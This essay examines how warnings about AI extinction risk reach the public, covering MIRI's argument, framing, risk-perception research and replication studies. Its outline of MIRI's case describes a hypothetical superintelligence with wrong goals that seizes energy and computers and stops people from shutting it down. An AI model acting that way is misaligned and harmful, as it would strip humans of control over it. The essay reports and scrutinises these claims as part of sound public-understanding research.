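# AI risk as a matter of personal survival, and how the public comes to understand the AI arms race

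## What does it mean to call AI a threat to your own life?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most discussion of it concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built such a system, though the leading AI companies are trying to. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning has since spread from specialists to the news, bestselling books and the US Congress.

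Some people who pass on the warning say that humanity faces a risk, while others tell listeners that they and their children may die. Others leave out extinction and talk about jobs, and many officials and executives talk about a race with China. Researchers don't have to settle whether the warning is right to study whether audiences notice, believe or act on a message, but it helps to know what the warning is.

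### How superintelligence could kill everyone

The outline below mostly follows *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the question for more than two decades.

1. Companies are trying to build AI that can do any mental work a person can do, and nothing about the human level makes progress stop there. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest.
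2. A system this capable would pursue goals. That implies nothing about feelings. The chess program Stockfish steers every game toward a win and works around whatever its opponent does, and long, difficult tasks in the real world call for the same persistence.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose what those goals are. They do not write a modern AI system line by line; they train it and then look at how it behaves. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 of them, describe a small case of this going wrong. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place.
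4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore tend to take control of energy, materials and computers, and to stop people from interfering. It need not hate anyone, any more than builders hate the weeds on a construction site.
5. People would lose that contest. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Everyone would die, including the people who built the system.

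A shorter version, *The basic case for doom*, has only four steps. In both versions the conclusion depends on every step, so modest disagreements about each one compound into large differences in the final probability. Someone who gives each of the longer version's five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 33%, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at about 3%. MIRI's research leaders, who find every step strong, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

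Experts dispute the steps. Some argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, and a recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates such scenarios as only weakly plausible. Experts also dispute the probability. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

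### Why a risk to everyone is a risk to you

Extinction leaves no survivors, so anyone alive when it happens dies in it. Written out:

P(AI kills you) ≥ P(AI causes human extinction during your lifetime)

The sign is "greater than or equal to" because AI could also kill you in some lesser disaster.

In a disaster short of extinction, the average person's chance of dying is lower than the chance that the disaster happens. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. If a disaster with a 5% chance killed one person in ten at random, any one person's chance of dying in it would be 0.5%,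 and it would be reasonable to expect to survive it. With a 5% chance of extinction, each person's chance of dying is the full 5%.

But an extinction in the year 2200 would kill nobody who hears the warning today, so the warning is personal only if the speaker also means "soon". Researchers in the 2023 survey answered a question that combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive, and the question had no deadline. Their median answer of 5% therefore does not mean a 5% chance of being killed.

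A person can agree that AI might end humanity and still feel no personal alarm, because "humanity" is an abstraction and the claim doesn't describe how the danger would reach them. Some people never connect the threat to their own lives, and others see the connection but avoid thinking about it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he had actively resisted thinking about the subject because of what he might then feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

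Researchers measure this gap by asking people how likely they think a danger is to harm society (a societal risk judgment) and how likely they think it is to harm them personally (a personal risk judgment). For example, 41% of Americans expect climate change to do a large amount of harm to the world over the next 50 years, but only 16% expect that much harm to themselves, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*.

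Those climate answers are consistent, because heat and floods will hit some places much harder than others, and a person in a cool inland town may well be right to expect less harm than average. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found a milder gap, with 40% of adults expecting AI's effect on society to be negative and 31% expecting a negative effect on themselves. Those answers are also consistent, since the question covered every kind of effect over 20 years. Human extinction, however, would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of it in the next 20 years at 10%, and expects to live that long otherwise, cannot consistently put their own chance of dying in it at 2%. If people give such answers anyway, the gap reflects how they think about risk rather than a real difference in exposure.

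### Three ways of presenting AI

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it stands out. Shoppers get a different impression of a yogurt labeled "90% fat-free" than of the same yogurt labeled "10% fat." Under the communication scholar Robert Entman's widely used definition, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, a frame also promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. With AI, much of the trouble lies in the view a frame promotes of what to do.

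Survival framing presents AI as something that may kill the listener and the people they love. For example, a speaker might say, "If companies build superintelligence, you and your children will probably die." The implied remedy is to stop building it, or at least to wait.

Proximate-harm framing presents AI in terms of harms already visible in daily life, such as lost jobs or damage to children: "AI is taking entry-level jobs, and chatbots are keeping our teenagers up at night." The natural remedies for these harms are measures such as retraining, age limits and rules for particular products.

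Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one side must win by moving faster: "If we slow down, China will build the most powerful AI first and set the rules for everyone."

A single speaker can mix all of these, but the survival and race framings collide on a point of fact. A race is worth winning only if the winner controls the prize. MIRI denies exactly this: on its account a superintelligence would kill its own developers along with everybody else, so it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first. (People who use survival framing talk about a "race" too. They mean a reckless rush that everyone loses, which is not race framing in the sense used here.)

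The dispute over whether to present AI as a threat to survival or to focus on nearer harms is mostly about tactics. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has often been told that people worried about AI should keep quiet about extinction and talk about job losses or the water that data centers use. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects this advice. He argues that audiences notice when speakers push arguments they themselves consider secondary, and that rules against deepfakes would do nothing to stop superintelligence. The point about deepfakes follows from his premises. He supports the claim about audiences with his own experience of meetings in Washington, where the people willing to have dinner with him may not resemble the public.

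### Who is speaking

Campaign groups and nonprofits produce much of the survival framing. They include MIRI and 80,000 Hours, a career advice group that made *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, a video about the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. The presenters interviewed a sitting member of Congress, a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump, and Soares, and they set up a web page with things for viewers to do next.

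Researchers also discuss the threat, often by estimating its probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, recently put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but also said that anybody who offers such figures is making a wild guess. The press has asked the question bluntly, as in the CBS News headline *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

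Some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology their companies sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10% to 25%. Some politicians repeat these warnings. Soares describes a dinner where guests "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that his own fear was AI that improves itself and kills everyone, perhaps within three years.

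People can now also ask chatbots for an estimate. When Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models in November 2026, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers vary far more. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce what people have written, including published surveys, so someone who asks several of them may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

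### What a study can tell us

A poll with a well-drawn sample can show how common a belief is in a population at one moment, and repeated polls can show whether the belief is spreading. A poll alone cannot show why people hold the belief, and its results depend heavily on whether the pollster brings the subject up.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, as distinct from what they think of it when asked. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), give the example of a pandemic that makes voters stop thinking about immigration for a while, without necessarily changing their opinion of it.

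Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports answers from more than 10,000 Americans since 2023, and the cost of living, the economy and inflation were consistently among them. A person could sincerely tell one pollster that AI may destroy humanity and another that the biggest problem is the price of groceries. Kustov and Dennison point out that some people answer the open question with what they think others care about, and that it mixes up importance with how bad a problem currently is.

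Researchers can test whether a message changes minds by running a survey experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to read different texts. Suppose 1,000 people read the survival sentence above and another 1,000 read the one about jobs, and 60% of the first group and 52% of the second then support a pause in AI development. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else besides the text they read. With groups of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points either way, so an 8-point gap is hard to explain except by the texts. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts beyond the survey, or whether anyone would have read the text without being paid to.

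In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a message, often without a comparison group. This design suits real events, such as lectures, where researchers can't randomly assign who attends. It can show that people's answers changed. The speaker may have persuaded them, but they may also have wanted to be polite, or have thought harder about a question the second time.

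The results also depend on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event on AI risk at Harvard where the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. The average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2%. The two questions differed somewhat, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, but most of the audience clearly knew the idea already. Their answers afterwards are therefore weak evidence of how the same talk would affect people who would never have thought of attending.

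## Why do some technologies frighten the public more than others?

Car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Researchers have studied mismatches like this since the late 1960s and have found that the number of deaths explains only part of what people fear. Their fear also depends on whether they chose the risk, whether anyone seems to understand it, how many people it could kill at once, and what they hear about it from others.

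### Chosen risks and imposed ones

How safe does a technology have to be before the public accepts it? The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, looked for the answer in accident statistics rather than in opinions. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so the risks people already live with should reveal the risks they are willing to accept. He then compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in dollars. The public, he concluded, will accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an imposed hazard such as food preservatives, if the benefit is the same. He also concluded that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit:

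acceptable risk ∝ benefit³

An activity that is twice as beneficial could then be eight times as dangerous before people objected.

Other writers often cited these numbers, but they rest on very little. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, went back to Starr's data and found that the curve for imposed risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best-fitting curve rose with the sixth power of the benefit instead of the third, while the best fit for voluntary risks was a power of 1.8. Those two curves cross, so no single ratio can separate them. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect what people accept, and Starr had hedged his numbers more carefully than many who quoted him. (He also counted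 driving as an imposed risk, which plenty of drivers would dispute.)

Accident statistics record how many people died, but not how many deaths people expected when they made their choices.

### Asking people what they fear

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and several colleagues started asking people directly. They gave questionnaires to members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, and published the results in 1978. Their approach became known as the psychometric method. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure, which they repeated almost unchanged in 2013:

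1. Participants rank 30 activities and technologies, such as bicycles, surgery and nuclear power, by the risk of dying from them. They give the least risky one a score of 10 and score the rest relative to it, so a score of 200 means twenty times as risky.
2. They rate each of the 30 on nine scales from 1 to 7, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.
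3. The researchers average everyone's answers, which leaves each hazard with nine numbers.
4. They use a statistical technique called factor analysis to replace the nine scales with a smaller set.

Factor analysis summarizes ratings that overlap. A school could do the same with exam results: if pupils who do well in algebra nearly always do well in geometry, a single score for mathematics captures most of what the two marks show. The scales overlap in much the same way. In the 2013 data, how well people thought science understood a hazard correlated at 0.85 with how well they thought the people at risk understood it, where 1 would be a perfect match. With two factors, and after subtracting each scale's average, the rating of a hazard on any one scale is roughly

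rating ≈ a × (the hazard's dread) + b × (the hazard's unfamiliarity)

where a and b show how strongly that scale reflects each factor. The analysis estimates both from the data. Dread is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity, which the researchers call "unknown risk", combines newness, delayed harm and a lack of knowledge.

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online and kept the answers of 75. The ranking of the 30 hazards by risk had barely changed in 35 years (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.83). These are the average ratings for three of them:

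| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Immediate death (1) to delayed (7) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to the people at risk | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
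| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Overall risk score (least risky = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but people see them very differently. They regard X-rays as a slow, somewhat mysterious hazard that never kills many people at once, and they can think about it calmly. Cars are familiar, and people believe that careful drivers have some control over what happens. People strongly dread nuclear power, which is also less familiar to them than cars.

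Dread has the stronger effect on overall fear. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier ordinary people think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts judge risk mostly by the number of deaths a hazard causes in a year.

When researchers ask ordinary people to estimate annual deaths, their answers are fairly close to the technical estimates, so they must mean something wider by "risk". *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 paper from the same research group, shows that for nuclear power they were worried about a disaster. The researchers asked how many people would die if the next year were a disastrous one. Almost 40% of participants expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had put the worst credible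 accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in any year. The participants may well have been wrong about the size of the disaster, but a count of last year's deaths could not have reassured them about it. Death counts are even less useful for superintelligence, because it does not exist yet and so has caused no deaths.

*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (2025) looks for an evolutionary reason why people exaggerate the risks they dread. It also notes that fear of terrorism can draw money away from education and healthcare, where it may do more good.

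Fear also doesn't always lead people to demand action. In the older data, perceived risk correlated strongly with the wish to reduce it (0.81). By 2013 the correlation had almost vanished. Handguns got the highest risk score, 77, yet participants on average found the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. They were also content with the current risk of smoking, but wanted skiing to be roughly 7 to 12 times safer. These odd answers suggest that the question, which people in a pilot study found taxing, did not work very well.

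### Memory, feeling and trust

The nine scales describe how people see a hazard, but not how they came to see it that way, which depends partly on memory. The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, people recall a plane crash on the news more easily than thousands of uneventful flights.

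Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that this habit explains one of their own results. Since 1978, ratings of private flying had moved two points toward "kills many at once", and ratings of handguns had moved nearly as far. They ran the survey in August 2013, weeks after an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida left seven people dead. Their explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data, and the plane in San Francisco was not private.

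People also judge technologies by feeling. Under the affect heuristic, someone who likes a technology tends to assume that it is both useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it tends to assume the reverse, though many useful things are dangerous. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across research on nuclear energy, genetically modified food and other technologies. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Many who read that the benefits were high also lowered their estimate of the risk, even though they had learned nothing about it.

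The 2013 survey found no relationship between the average risk and benefit scores of the 30 hazards. However, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked separate groups about risks and benefits, so no one's feelings about a hazard could influence both answers. This makes the effect harder to see.

Trust matters most when people cannot judge a technology's safety for themselves. Hardly anyone can inspect a reactor's safety systems, so most people have to rely on whoever runs or regulates it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities judged risks to be lower, but mainly for hazards they knew little about. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, lists trust, familiarity and privacy among the main influences on how people perceive risk.

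### How one accident can change an industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Even so, regulators tightened their rules, operators around the world ran their reactors less, and reactors became more expensive to build and run. (American utilities had already been ordering fewer reactors for several years, so the accident doesn't explain the industry's whole decline.) Slovic and colleagues think people took the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

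They tested this idea in two small studies. In one, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents that differed in how much they revealed. A bus skidding on ice, for example, tells people nothing new about buses, whereas a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car casts doubt on every car of that model. The number of deaths determined how much suffering the women thought an accident had caused, but it did not affect how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted to put into preventing a repeat. Those ratings depended on how much the accident revealed.

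In the other study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would signal worse to come. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined. The accidents were hypothetical and the students were not representative of the public, but the result fits Three Mile Island well. If it carries over to AI, an incident that suggests the developers have lost control could cause great alarm even if it hurts nobody.

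In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, fitted such cases into a broader theory, the social amplification of risk. News of an event passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends, any of whom can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lawsuits or new laws, which can reach companies that had nothing to do with the event. The theory is useful for organizing a case history but hard to test, because almost any public reaction, from panic to indifference, can be explained afterward as the result of someone amplifying the risk or playing it down.

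In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific process, the availability cascade. Suppose a few residents say that a chemical in the water is making their children ill. Their neighbors hear the story, find it more believable because it comes to mind more easily, and repeat it. Some people join in because so many others seem worried, and some because they don't want to look callous. Eventually politicians have to respond, whether or not the chemical is harmful. Activists who understand this process can try to start a cascade.

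Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly that governments would spend heavily on minor hazards as a result. But a true warning can spread in the same way, and so can silence, when people keep a worry to themselves because nobody else has mentioned it.

### When information divides people

Early polls on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a meter, seemed to support a version of the idea that people will agree about a new technology once they learn the facts. Few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but those who said they did were much more likely to believe that its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers expected support to grow as awareness spread.

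In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested that expectation in an experiment with 1,862 people. Some received no information about nanotechnology, while others read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. The information increased disagreement. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, readers with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to favor free markets and established authority, were more likely to see more benefit than risk. Readers with egalitarian and communitarian values, who care more about equality and collective welfare, were more likely to see more risk than benefit. The information also increased disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

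People fit evidence about a danger to the values they already hold, which the researchers call cultural cognition. This also explains how the earlier polls could show a link between knowledge and approval even if knowledge changed nobody's mind. People who like technology in general are more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in a Nanotechnology Project announcement that if nanotechnology gained a higher profile, attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology never became a big enough public issue to test that forecast. The experiment does show that a balanced text does not guarantee that its readers will agree, at least on a subject new to most of them.

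### What the ratings miss

Most psychometric results rest on averages, so they help explain why the typical person fears reactors more than bicycles but are much less useful for explaining why some people fear reactors and others don't. Slovic and colleagues examined the individual answers of 95 people. For each of 30 hazards, they tested whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The correlation reached 0.20, which is still weak, for only 13 hazards. The researchers attributed part of this to noise, since careless answers and personal habits in using a scale largely cancel out in an average but not in one person's ratings. An earlier study of nuclear power, which deliberately mixed environmentalists with nuclear engineers and others, did find many of the usual relationships among its 367 individuals.

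The results also depend on which hazards and rating scales researchers choose. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. Two factors still accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but dread accounted for most of that, and newness and lack of knowledge did not form a clearly separate factor.

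The nine scales predicted about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought the 1,004 items were. Adding data on which words people associate with one another raised the figure to 91%, so the scales leave out something relevant to perceived risk. Part of it may be what a hazard reminds people of. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales were quite different from theirs.

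Choice and control may also need their own category. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine scales to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, involuntary exposure and lack of control formed a third factor, separate from dread and unfamiliarity. That grouping fits AI awkwardly, because people use AI by choice but fear losing control of it.

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a broader objection, that the method focuses on how individuals think and neglects the social processes that determine which dangers a society worries about. Kahan and colleagues partly address this objection by considering cultural values.

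### Where AI fits

The term "AI" is less specific than "nuclear power". It can mean a chatbot, a program that reads medical scans or a future superintelligence, and a person may reasonably feel calm about one and terrified of another. Researchers often ask people to weigh the risks and benefits of separate uses. In one such study, reported by Dolan (2025) in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, perceived usefulness shaped people's opinions more than fear of harm did. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the public gives AI's risks about half as much weight as its benefits, and academic AI experts give them about a third as much. These findings concern applications and may not carry over to a danger as extreme as extinction.

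In theory, superintelligence should frighten people more than nuclear power does. If the argument that it would cause human extinction is right, the danger is new, poorly understood even by its developers, impossible for individuals to avoid by being careful, and fatal to everyone. A chatbot is nearly the opposite. People open it when they want help with a letter, close it when they are done, and see the benefit immediately. The contrast resembles the one between a nuclear reactor and an X-ray machine, except that people know those are different machines, while the companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build superintelligence.

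The apparent choice over whether to use AI is also misleading. Some people use it only because an employer or school expects it, and extinction would also kill people who never use it. Under Starr's distinction, using a chatbot is a voluntary risk and superintelligence is an imposed one. Someone who thinks of both as "AI" may judge superintelligence by the looser standard that people apply to voluntary risks.

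*AGI imagined* (2026) predicts that daily use will make AI seem safer. As people become familiar with AI and have good experiences with it, they should come to see it as ordinary infrastructure, as long as the dangers do not materialize in the meantime. The psychometric research partly supports this, since familiar hazards usually frighten people less.

The evidence so far is less encouraging for that view. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' opinions of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them started using AI tools. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. But one year is a short time, and people can come to like a product while distrusting the people who make it.

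The same study found that opinions of AI science were less politicized than opinions of climate science. If the nanotechnology experiment is a guide, that could change as people learn more about AI, even if what they learn is balanced.

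## Why does a danger to everyone not feel like a danger to me?

People can learn from the news that something is dangerous without concluding that they are in danger themselves. In *Mass media and judgments of risk*, Tyler and Cook (1984) proposed that news normally has this effect, and they called the idea the impersonal impact hypothesis. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether media reports change people's sense of risk at all, and Tyler and Cook suspected that those studies had mixed up judgments of risk to society with judgments of personal risk. In three studies that measured the two separately, media reports mostly changed judgments of risk to society.

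It is often sensible to read the news this way. A report on burglaries across the country provides little information about one particular street, and the people who live there have better evidence. The pattern has exceptions. In 1995, Leslie Snyder and Ruby Rouse found that vivid and dramatized coverage of AIDS was also related to people's sense of their own risk. So the hypothesis may describe ordinary news reports better than it describes films or personal stories.

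If AI follows the usual pattern, a year of headlines about extinction could persuade many people that AI is a serious problem for the world but leave hardly any of them feeling personally threatened.

### Unrealistic optimism

People also tend to think that bad things happen to others. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely.

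In a second study, Weinstein tested one explanation, that people think of their own advantages and forget that others have advantages too. He had students list the factors that affected their chances, then gave the lists to another group. Reading the lists made the second group less optimistic but did not remove the bias.

It seems impossible for most people to be safer than average, but with rare misfortunes it isn't. Suppose an illness will strike 50 of 1,000 students, so that the average risk is 5%, and suppose every student somehow knows their own fate. Then 950 of them correctly say that their risk is below average. If they answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the average answer is

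(950 × −3 + 50 × 3) / 1,000 = −2.7

The group looks very optimistic, although everyone in it is right. Real people know much less about their futures, but those who have healthy parents or don't smoke know something about their risks. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised this kind of objection in a paper with the same main title as Weinstein's, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), and showed that unbiased answers can produce the usual pattern for purely statistical reasons. *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism*, a later review, still describes the bias as commonplace, though within known limits.

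The statistical problem doesn't arise with human extinction, because nobody's risk of dying in it is really below average. Extinction also removes one of the usual reasons for feeling safe, the belief that one can avoid a danger by being careful, though a few people may imagine surviving on a remote farm. People who are optimistic about AI may more often think "they'll sort it out before then", which is optimism about everyone's chances and not just their own.

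### Does it help to bring a danger closer?

Psychological distance is how far away something feels. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, the psychologists who developed the idea, distinguish four kinds. An event can be far off in time, be far away in space, concern people unlike oneself, or seem unlikely to happen. They argue that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail, so a couple might think about love when their wedding is a year away and about the seating plan when it is on Saturday.

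Many climate campaigners concluded that they should talk less about polar bears and more about the local river. In a British survey that Alexa Spence and colleagues published in 2012, people who felt that climate change was close were generally more concerned about it. This seemed to support the campaigners, but people who are already worried may pay more attention to what is happening nearby. Experiments are more informative. In 2017, Jones, Hine and Marks gave 333 Australians messages that made the effects of climate change seem either near or far. The near version made climate change feel closer, and people who felt it was closer were more concerned and more willing to act.

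Other experiments found no such benefit. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2019) gave residents of the San Francisco Bay Area information about their local risk from rising seas. The information sometimes reduced concern among people who believed that climate change was happening, and it did not make residents willing to pay more for protective measures in the region. One possible reason is that a flood map also shows many people that their own street will stay dry. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found that most experiments that tried to reduce distance had not increased climate action. They also found that most people already saw climate change as happening here and now, which leaves little distance to remove.

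These results apply only partly to AI. Extinction would affect everyone, so a speaker does not need a local map to show that it would reach the listener. It more likely feels remote because people think it is far in the future or won't happen. Describing a death in the listener's own home is not going to persuade someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction.

### Death, exponential growth and the self

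*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three psychological barriers cause warnings about extinction from AI to fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Each barrier comes from a well-known line of research, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

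The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. It holds that people who are reminded that they will die protect themselves from the anxiety by clinging to their self-esteem and to the values of their culture. In a standard experiment from 1994, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had some Americans reflect on their own death, then asked them and a control group to judge the writers of two essays, one favorable to the United States and one critical of it. Those who had thought about death preferred the favorable writer more strongly than the control group did.

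Hundreds of later studies reported similar effects, and one review put the average at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Then 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half of them followed detailed advice from experts on the theory, including some of the original researchers, and the others worked from the published description. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report in *Many Labs 4* that neither group reproduced the effect. The combined estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

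Klein and colleagues do not conclude that the original finding was false. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time. Some psychologists still trust the effect because they have found it repeatedly in their own laboratories. But *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyzed the data in many ways and found evidence against the effect in most of them. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

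Another part of the theory has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a different experiment with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories across 11 countries and confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The thoughts were strongest right away, although the usual version of the theory predicts a delay because people are supposed to push such thoughts out of their minds at first.

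A warning that AI may kill you will probably make you think about death for a while. It is doubtful that this would make you defend your country more fiercely, and even if it did, that would not mean you had rejected the warning.

There is much stronger evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. For some series, as many as 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

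During the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast the virus would spread, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that telling people how long something takes to double, instead of its growth rate, partly corrects the mistake.

This bias could well make "within ten years" sound absurd to someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace. If AI's abilities on some measure doubled every six months, they would be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who expected every half-year to add as much as the first would predict only 11 times as great. The bias affects when people expect the danger to arrive, but it doesn't explain why someone who accepts the date would still feel safe. The basic argument for extinction also applies if progress is slow,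 though extinction would come later.

The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. In 1977, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker gave people a list of adjectives and asked one of four questions about each, such as whether it rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described them. In a surprise test afterward, people remembered about twice as many adjectives from the question about themselves as from the question about meaning. Symons and Johnson combined the later studies in 1997 and confirmed the effect, though the advantage was smaller over words that people had applied to someone else.

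Remembering adjectives is very different from acting on a threat. But people who remember a message better have more chance to act on it, so the effect gives a speaker a reason to say "you and your children" instead of "humanity". It is stronger evidence against abstract talk of extinction than against survival framing.

### When does fear lead to action?

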